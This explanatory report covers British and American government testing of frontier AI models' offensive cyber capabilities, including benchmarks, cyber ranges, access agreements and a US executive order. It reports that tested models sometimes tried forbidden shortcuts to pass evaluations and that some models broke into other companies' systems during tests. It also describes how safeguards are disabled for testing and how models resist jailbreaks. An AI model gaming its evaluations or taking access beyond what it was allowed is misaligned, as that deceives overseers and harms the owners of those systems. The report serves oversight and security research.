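# Government and third-party testing of the cyber capabilities of frontier AI models

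## What do these tests measure, and why do outsiders run them?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments and independent organisations test how well these models can attack computer systems, often before the developer releases them, which is called pre-deployment testing. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does most of this work. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Several companies and non-profit groups also run tests.

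The tests measure offensive cyber capability, meaning a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, either alone or while helping a person. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. They call the combination an agent. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) defines a model as cyber-capable if, as an agent, it can perform offensive-security tasks: finding a vulnerability, exploiting it, moving from one machine to another inside a network, and chaining such steps together with the usual tools.

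Defenders need the same skills as attackers. Companies may pay people to break into their networks to find out whether they are safe, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for using AI in this way. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in 2026 in which teams from nine government organisations ran frontier models over public government code, which attackers could also have read. For £13,000 in model usage, the teams produced 407 findings, including critical weaknesses, all of which the departments have since repaired. In a joint report on OpenAI's model o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the American and British institutes were then called, wrote that the balance between attack and defence fluctuates and depends partly on factors outside the model. A high score on an offensive test therefore measures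 ability, and only indirectly danger.

### From written questions to real software

Question answering is the easiest kind of test to run and the least like a real attack. The earliest versions were multiple-choice, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* by Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes a more open format in which experts write a marking scheme, a second language model grades the answers against it, and the testers calibrate that grader against marks from human experts. A correct answer shows that the model knows something, but not that it could act on that knowledge or that an attacker would not have found the same thing with a search engine. AISI can study whether a model helps people more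 than existing tools do by comparing people who use each, but such studies take too long to run for every danger. It advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking exercise that the model passes by retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. The format comes from human competitions. Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks that Stanford researchers assembled from four professional contests, records how long the first human team took to solve each one, from under ten minutes to many hours. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own tasks by the experience a person would need. According to its review of trends, apprentice level means less than a year in the field, and expert level typically means ten years or more.

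Scoring is simple because the agent either submits the right text or does not, but a pass can mislead. The model may have memorised a published solution, which is why Irregular writes most of its challenges in-house and why 32 of the 47 challenges that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) set o1 were private. The model may also have taken a forbidden shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes attempted this, so AISI staff read the transcripts before they publish a result. A legitimate pass is good evidence of one skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), on a target built to be solvable, whereas real attacks take dozens of steps across many machines.

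Exploit-development benchmarks test a single hard step. The tester supplies a known flaw, and the model must write an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* compares, contains 898 cases from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. In each case the agent starts with an input that triggers the bug and has to extend it into a working exploit. Success matters because a published flaw is far more dangerous once somebody can write the exploit quickly. But these benchmarks don't test whether the model can discover the flaw, reach the machine or do anything after the exploit works. Public flaws also become less useful as test material over time. When OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, the company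 worried that the answers may have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a whole attack. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved to ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The Last Ones, the range AISI has used most in its published work, imitates a corporate network. The goal is to extract data from a protected internal database, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps in nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers count the steps completed, so they learn how far a model got even when it fails. Outside researchers have had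 little chance to repeat this kind of work because they lack open ranges, and a group at Fudan University published *AgentCyberRange* (2026) to supply some.

Ranges still make models look more capable than they would be against well-defended networks. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that tests should include active defenders. The network in AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, went through a security design review and contains no intentionally planted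 route to compromise, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But it also had no security team on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

Tests on real software come closest to measuring a model's ability to carry out real attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite in which the model faces current off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each task has a goal that testers can verify but no planted flaw, so the model may have to find a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about. A success is strong evidence of capability, but its significance depends on how the target was configured. In one case GPT-6 Astra took over a process in a common browser, but the testers had disabled the content sandbox that normally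 confines such a break-in, and a complete attack would have needed another exploit to escape it. Failures are harder to interpret because the target may have had no flaw that anyone could find. Outside the laboratory, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre reported that its agents produced candidate flaws far faster than people could check them, and warned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will be good at finding and fixing real flaws.

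### Elicitation, token budgets and safeguards

The same model can score well or badly on the same task, depending on how hard the testers try to draw out its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. The version of o1 that the two institutes received, for example, had trouble formatting its commands, so staff ran it on practice tasks, adjusted the prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran everything again. They kept the practice tasks separate from the scored ones because tuning on the scored tasks would have inflated the result. The result also depended on the choice of measure. On Cybench, o1 succeeded in 35% of single attempts but solved 45% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. Pass@10 is probably the more relevant figure for an attacker who can tell at once whether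 an attempt has worked.

Much of the recent argument about elicitation concerns the token budget. A token is a short piece of text, and the budget caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, and therefore how long it can work. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular in March 2026, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If *S* is the success rate and *T* the number of tokens per attempt, then over the range tested

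*S*(*T*) ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a little more than four doublings. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million. A run at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, which is little for an attacker, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several repeats of each.

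A score from a small budget may therefore be only a lower bound. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks of roughly two hours at 80% reliability; with 50 million, the estimate rose to 14 hours. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute keeps the 2.5-million cap for its long-running trend line because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap is sensible for comparing models over time, but the capped results are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model.

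Testers also ask developers to switch off safeguards: the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, the filters that block them and the monitoring that catches misuse. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the tester does not learn whether it could have done so, and someone else may later find a way around the refusal. In 2024 AISI listed what it needed, including a "helpful only" version of the model (one without the training to be harmless), control over the filters, and the means to train the model further. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 2026 confirms that AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can disable developers' cyber filters, and that the public cannot obtain the models without these filters.

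A test of capability therefore estimates what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards, and a test of safeguards measures how hard it is to get past them. OpenAI published results of both kinds for GPT-6 Astra, which was more capable and better guarded than its predecessor. Besides the perfect score on ExploitBench, SecurityWeek reported that the model declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts (attempts to talk it out of its refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor. The 91.5% figure is less reassuring if an attacker can try many times before the company closes the account.

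### The case for outside testing, and the reply

Developers run tests of all these kinds themselves, but the usual case for outside testing begins with their conflict of interest. A company with a launch date has a reason to stop testing early, and because a small testing budget yields a low score, it can get a comforting result without falsifying anything. It also decides which risks to look at. AISI argued in 2024 that outsiders have legitimacy because they lack this interest. Developers can also be suspected of overstating capabilities, because an alarming result advertises a powerful product. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics argued that the company was exaggerating, and the research organisation Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

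Government testers can also draw on knowledge that companies do not have, some of it classified. For the o1 test, specialists from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts. They judged how realistic the tasks were and how the model's abilities might matter in real operations.

Outside testing only partly solves the problem of comparing models from different companies. Companies choose their own tasks and budgets, and AISI and Irregular noted in March 2026 that not all of them reported the limits they had set. An outsider can run the same tests on every company's models, but US AISI and UK AISI warned that even their own report could not provide a reliable comparison of capabilities, because the agent software might suit some models better than others and they mostly had not controlled for the cost of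 running each model.

Developers can reply that they know their models best and can test them soonest, and the institutes partly concede this. AISI asks for regular technical discussions with the company staff who have the most experience with a model, and for the company's internal results to calibrate its own. Its most thorough tests take several weeks, which a release schedule may not allow. The joint o1 report acknowledged that a longer period of access would have supported clearer conclusions. Developers don't have to wait for access. In August 2026, OpenAI publicly warned of a possible shift in cyber capability before release, based on its own tests. Companies also sometimes disclose the limits of their methods. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) called its capture-the-flag and exploit tasks "partial proxies" that under-sample what matters in a real company network.

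The reply is a good argument for developers to test first, but it doesn't resolve the conflict of interest. AISI has presented outside tests as a complement to internal ones. It did not offer them as safety certification, because in 2024 it thought the science was too new to certify any system.

### From Bletchley to the new names, 2023–2025

State testing of frontier models took shape around the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating governments signed a declaration that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stressed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced an institute of the same name that week. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as the first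 state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. It had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024.

The two institutes agreed on 1 April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access. According to the AI Security Institute's chronology, they published their first joint pre-deployment test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November and their test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. For the o1 test, the US institute used Cybench and the UK institute used its own 47 challenges. They gave OpenAI their initial findings before the model's release.

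On 14 February 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". In June the US Department of Commerce also dropped "Safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

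## How does Britain test frontier models, and which other governments do?

Britain tests frontier models through AISI, with advice on cyberattacks from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI has no legal right to see a model before release and depends on developers to supply it. About ten other countries have similar institutes, but having one does not by itself give a government early access to models.

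### A directorate without legal powers

AISI describes itself as an independent evaluator. It is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it is part of the government. In July 2026, a statement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) on how it accounts for public money listed the agencies and public bodies it oversaw, such as the Met Office and UK Research and Innovation. Most of these have their own board or chief executive, and Acts of Parliament give some of them a degree of independence. AISI is not on the list. It is a directorate of the department itself and answers to ministers through the department's most senior civil servant. Ministers can quickly expand or redirect such a body.

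In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to a new one. In October the AI Security Institute still called itself a directorate of DSIT on its website.

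AISI had about two dozen researchers in February 2024. DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. Some of the senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the government pays less. AISI mentions "substantial funding and computing resources" on its website but gives no sum.

With more staff, AISI could build harder tests itself. It worked with the security company Trail of Bits on an early cyber study, which it presented at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The company's experts divided an attack into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and stealing data, and compared language models with human experts on each. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, concluded that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The evidence was weak because it rested on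 the experts' judgement and included no comparison with novices working without AI.

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change that. They cite the 17 days in autumn 2026 when AISI lost early access because the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had now declined twice within a month to submit a model for testing.

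The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the problem in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and a public body disagree about whether a model is safe. A right of access would not guarantee such action either, and the committee listed the lack of a power to stop deployments as a separate gap.

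The government had already moved some way towards compulsion. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Such a power might be hard to enforce because, as the committee observed, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Compulsion could also reduce the technical help that the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets from company staff, since a company could comply with the letter of a law and volunteer very little. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the month the clause was tabled, AISI said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

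### What the National Cyber Security Centre contributes

NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and normally works to protect British organisations from attack. It therefore knows things that AISI cannot learn by running models, such as how a well-protected network is set up. After Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI consulted NCSC to build a series of harder ranges. Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

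NCSC also helps the AI Security Institute (AISI) turn test results into practical advice. When AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, it told organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, an NCSC scheme for protection against common online threats. AISI and NCSC had also written jointly about how defenders can prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves. After two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

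Since the summer of 2026, NCSC has also helped AISI secure its test systems, after an incident led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### The agreements with developers

At the Bletchley summit, 11 countries and the leading companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, first made a political agreement to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to a 2024 account by the AI Security Institute (AISI). More specific arrangements followed, and DSIT wrote in its annual report that AISI had "secured access agreements with the major frontier developers", but did not name the companies or set out the terms in that passage.

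Under DSIT's published *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange more technical information about the models' capabilities and security risks. It will also work with the government to "explore AI-enhanced approaches to national cyber resilience", including ways to find and fix threats at scale.

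These commitments are loose. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and lasts 36 months from the final signature. The parties did not define "priority" or specify whether access begins before release, how long testers will have, whether Google will switch off safeguards, or what AISI may publish. They also did not mention cyber testing. They allowed for separate binding agreements, which may settle some of these points.

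The document also covers commercial matters. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. The parties state that signing will neither help nor harm Google in competitions for contracts. Even so, a government that may buy a company's products has a reason to stay on good terms with it, which somewhat weakens the claim that state testers have no stake in the result.

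On 11 December 2025, the day DSIT published this memorandum, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate one. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, described it as an agreement on foundational safety and security research. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the two teams will share data and ideas and publish together. AISI listed two initial subjects, the monitoring of models' written reasoning and the effect of AI on the economy. The research memorandum builds on the existing testing of Google's models but does not appear to extend it to new cyber work.

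### One test, from selection to report

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Public accounts of that test and two 2024 descriptions of AISI's method together cover most of the process, though AISI may have changed some details since.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot test every release, so it first has to choose a model. In 2024 it estimated which models were most likely to have harmful capabilities, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. It concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It also saw a case for testing again later, for instance after a large update or when outsiders discover a new way to get more capability from a released model.

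The next stage is access, which requires considerable secrecy because an unreleased model is a commercial secret. AISI gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name, and it admits only people on a named list. It also wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because logged tests could end up in a later model's training data.

The version of a model that AISI receives matters as much as when it receives it. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). To gain time, AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model sufficiently similar to the one the developer will release. In 2024 it had not yet worked out how to define "sufficiently similar". A developer that kept training after AISI had finished could in principle release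 a more capable model than the one AISI tested.

Before AISI has access to a model, its staff design, review and approve the tests and draft a report that includes the kinds of claims they expect to make. AISI compares this to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a method before they see any data. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because they can only tune them on the model itself. Preparing early is mainly meant to save time when a release is close, but it should also make it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

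A range takes much longer to prepare than a set of questions. Experts spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). AISI expected it to last for some time, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in a little over five hours. AISI can't use a range to compare the newest models if they always solve it, so it has to start building the next one well before it knows what the next model can do.

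AISI runs each test several times. Mythos Preview, for example, had ten attempts at The Last Ones, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and finished three. For comparison on Zero Energy, AISI ran an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. AISI has reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models.

In 2024 AISI was piloting a scheme in which early results determine how much testing a model gets. Staff begin with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If these suggest that a model is more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area, staff spend another one to two weeks adapting their methods to the model, examining individual successes and failures, and bringing in some experts to probe it. A large jump in capability or a worrying finding at that stage leads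 to several weeks of intensive testing, sometimes including studies of human users. This approach saves staff time, but it relies heavily on the automated tests. If they miss a dangerous ability, staff don't do the closer work that might have found it. AISI acknowledged this risk and called it an open scientific question.

AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before the model's release, while the company can still change its safeguards. It does not guarantee that this feedback is accurate. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might involve national security. Its account of its method that year does not mention developers reviewing AISI's text before publication, so the account leaves unclear whether a company can ask for changes.

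### What AISI publishes, and why it does not certify models

In February 2024 AISI said it aimed to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results" and would hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a result. As a result, outsiders cannot fully check its work.

AISI now publishes more than it did at first. When it released early results in May 2024, it declined to say whose models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, combined results from over 30 models to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). By 2026 AISI was naming models, giving the number of attempts and the token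 budgets, and explaining how its ranges differed from real networks. Readers need these details to judge a score, even without seeing the tasks.

AISI does not certify models as safe, partly because the science is new. It also wrote in 2024 that its tests were not comprehensive, that it was not a regulator, and that it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release their models. AISI had also found that a model's performance can differ greatly from one kind of cyber task to another, so a poor score in one area is not evidence that the model is harmless in others.

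A certificate would also need a pass mark. AISI wrote in 2024 that, ideally, thresholds would be set in advance for capabilities that would probably lead to unacceptable outcomes without further protection. It had begun work on them and thought governments should play a significant part. Two years later, the Commons committee listed the lack of definitions for acceptable harm and risk thresholds as the first gap. Better tests alone would not fill that gap, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The committee argued that this decision must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament.

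Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose certifying the testers instead. AISI would help set requirements for British testing firms, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them. This avoids claiming that any model is safe. But it would take AISI beyond its current remit as a research body, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff.

### Other governments

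According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have organisations similar to AISI, and many had British help setting them up. Singapore and South Korea also have such institutes. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the open-source software in which AISI writes its tests. Using the same software makes it easier for one government to repeat another's test, if both have access to the model.

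The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and some also have agreements with each other. In May 2026 Britain signed a memorandum with Australia, whose own institute was still being set up. The two countries aim to share information on AI capabilities and good testing practice, carry out joint research and support the network (Australian Government, 2026). Their work will cover the use of frontier AI in cyberattacks and in defence, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). Australia will learn from Britain's experience, but none of the stated aims would give Australian testers access to unreleased models.

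That is the main obstacle for most countries. The United States has leading developers, and its institute has tested models jointly with AISI before release. A government without such companies needs the consent of foreign ones, and may also need their government not to object, as Britain discovered in September 2026. China signed the Bletchley declaration and also has leading developers. Many of them publish their models' weights, which lets other countries test those models without permission, but only after release. The Commons committee wants Britain to seek wider agreement through a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The committee has called for evidence on what Britain's role should be.

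## How does the United States test frontier models?

American testers are better placed than British ones because most leading developers are American, but both groups depend on voluntary access. Since 2024 CAISI, a civilian body, has tested models under agreements with individual developers. In June 2026 President Trump assigned the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects government systems, to decide which models have cyber capabilities that require special handling. Officials finished the rules for this system in August 2026 but kept them private.

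### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to provide access to its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include the other frontier developers.

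Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements with CAISI by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta is not among the five developers named so far. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

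Under the agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release and do other research with the company. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as they do for AISI. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where staff can presumably draw on secret knowledge of real attacks.

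By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. This figure is hard to compare with the roughly 30 models AISI had tested, because CAISI may have evaluated the same model more than once. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned cyberattacks. In its summary of the agreements, NIST mentions no minimum time for testing, no rule on publication and no consequence if CAISI finds a model dangerous. NIST expects testing to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so developers decide what to change.

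CAISI also has duties that could conflict with its testing. When the Commerce Department reformed the institute in June 2025, NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is now charged with leading "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks, concentrating on demonstrable ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It must also assess foreign models and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. This last duty gives it some reason not to embarrass American AI companies.

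The longer name in that title dates from autumn 2026. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and federal agencies began to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, as NASA explains in its updated page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). Much of the centre's published work still appears under the name CAISI.

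### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns the defence of government networks and critical infrastructure, and includes a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3, which deals with testing, gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system. The Department of Defense, which the order calls the Department of War, was to act through the director of the NSA. The Department of Homeland Security was to act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks.

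Their first task was to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also maintain it, because a fixed set of tests soon becomes too easy for new models. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model did but has no right to the results.

The departments then had to set the capability threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number or description of that threshold. It depends on what a model can do, not on the model's size or the computing power used to train it. The threshold can therefore cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exclude a large one that is not. But nobody can be sure whether a model is covered until somebody has tested it.

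The director of the NSA makes the determination, but must first consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The three departments consult NIST, CAISI's parent, about the system as a whole, but the director of the NSA is not required to consult it on the determination.

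The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A participating company can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered model. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

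The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public launch. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to a hospital network on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, and the public might wait until well after March. The order does not set the time between the partner release and the public launch. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer less and still be within the framework. Even the full 30 days would allow only about one round of intensive testing and leave little time for the developer to fix a problem and have the model retested. The Congressional Research Service listed too short a review as one way the system could miss risks.

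In return, the framework must include appropriate requirements to protect developers, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, misconduct by insiders, and how the government may use the model and what it may disclose. The Congressional Research Service warned that a government holding several unreleased models, with details of their weaknesses, becomes an attractive target for spies, and that companies may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the terms before opting in, since the order left the details to negotiation. Under a standard clause, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that wants enforceable protection would need a separate contract.

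Limits on use matter especially because the government is a customer as well as a tester. Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum telling defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems to collect intelligence, so it might have more than a defensive interest in a model that is very good at finding flaws.

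Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use the section as the legal basis for such a requirement. Congress could still pass one, and the Congressional Research Service mentions a bill that would make evaluation before deployment compulsory for certain models. The clause also does not limit the government's powers under other laws. By July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

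Ropes & Gray expects the framework could become nearly compulsory without any change in the law. Once most large developers take part, a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation, and others may treat participation as the standard of care. This seems plausible for companies that also want government contracts. The pressure would have less effect on a developer outside the United States, which might hesitate to give an unreleased model to a foreign intelligence agency whatever its American rivals do.

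### From a standards body to an intelligence agency

In the o1 test of 2024, the NSA and CISA only advised the civilian institute. Section 3 largely reverses these roles for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The NSA's director now makes the central decision, and NIST is one of several advisers.

The change makes sense because the NSA's staff know how skilled attackers work and which defences stop them, and much of this knowledge is secret. They can test a model against methods that CAISI could not describe in an unclassified report. CAISI's agreements already allowed classified testing, but its remit is to lead unclassified work.

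The drawback is that nobody outside the government will get to comment on the NSA's criteria, whereas NIST usually develops its guidance in public. For example, CAISI's draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person, is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. They would have to ask, and a company could delay asking if it preferred not to know.

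The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements, so a developer could in principle submit the same model to CAISI under its agreement and to the NSA under the framework. Section 3 does not explain how the two kinds of test relate to each other. The Congressional Research Service found the order unclear about which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources. The order provided no new funding.

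### A finished framework that stayed private

The White House announced on 3 August that the tests were ready, days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. Anthropic was invited to a meeting about the tests on 4 August, and The Information reported that OpenAI and Google were also invited.

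The government met its deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Classification therefore does not explain why the government has withheld the rest of the framework. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still not public.

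OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but they have not necessarily agreed to use the final version. At the end of August a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go further than section 3 of the order, which provides for access only to covered ones. Wider access makes some practical sense, since the NSA has to test a model to find out whether it is covered, but the order gives the agency no power to insist on it.

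The government has not said publicly which models, if any, the director has designated, or how far above existing models the threshold lies. It is also unclear whether a developer must wait for the NSA to finish testing before releasing a model to trusted partners, and what happens if the developer and the NSA disagree about a result. No list of participants is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the system covers all American frontier developers or only a few companies that were already cooperating.

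The White House added to this arrangement on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord that, like the NSA's tests, is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies signed, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the audits are to be independent and that the companies also agreed to protect against models gaining unintended access to systems.

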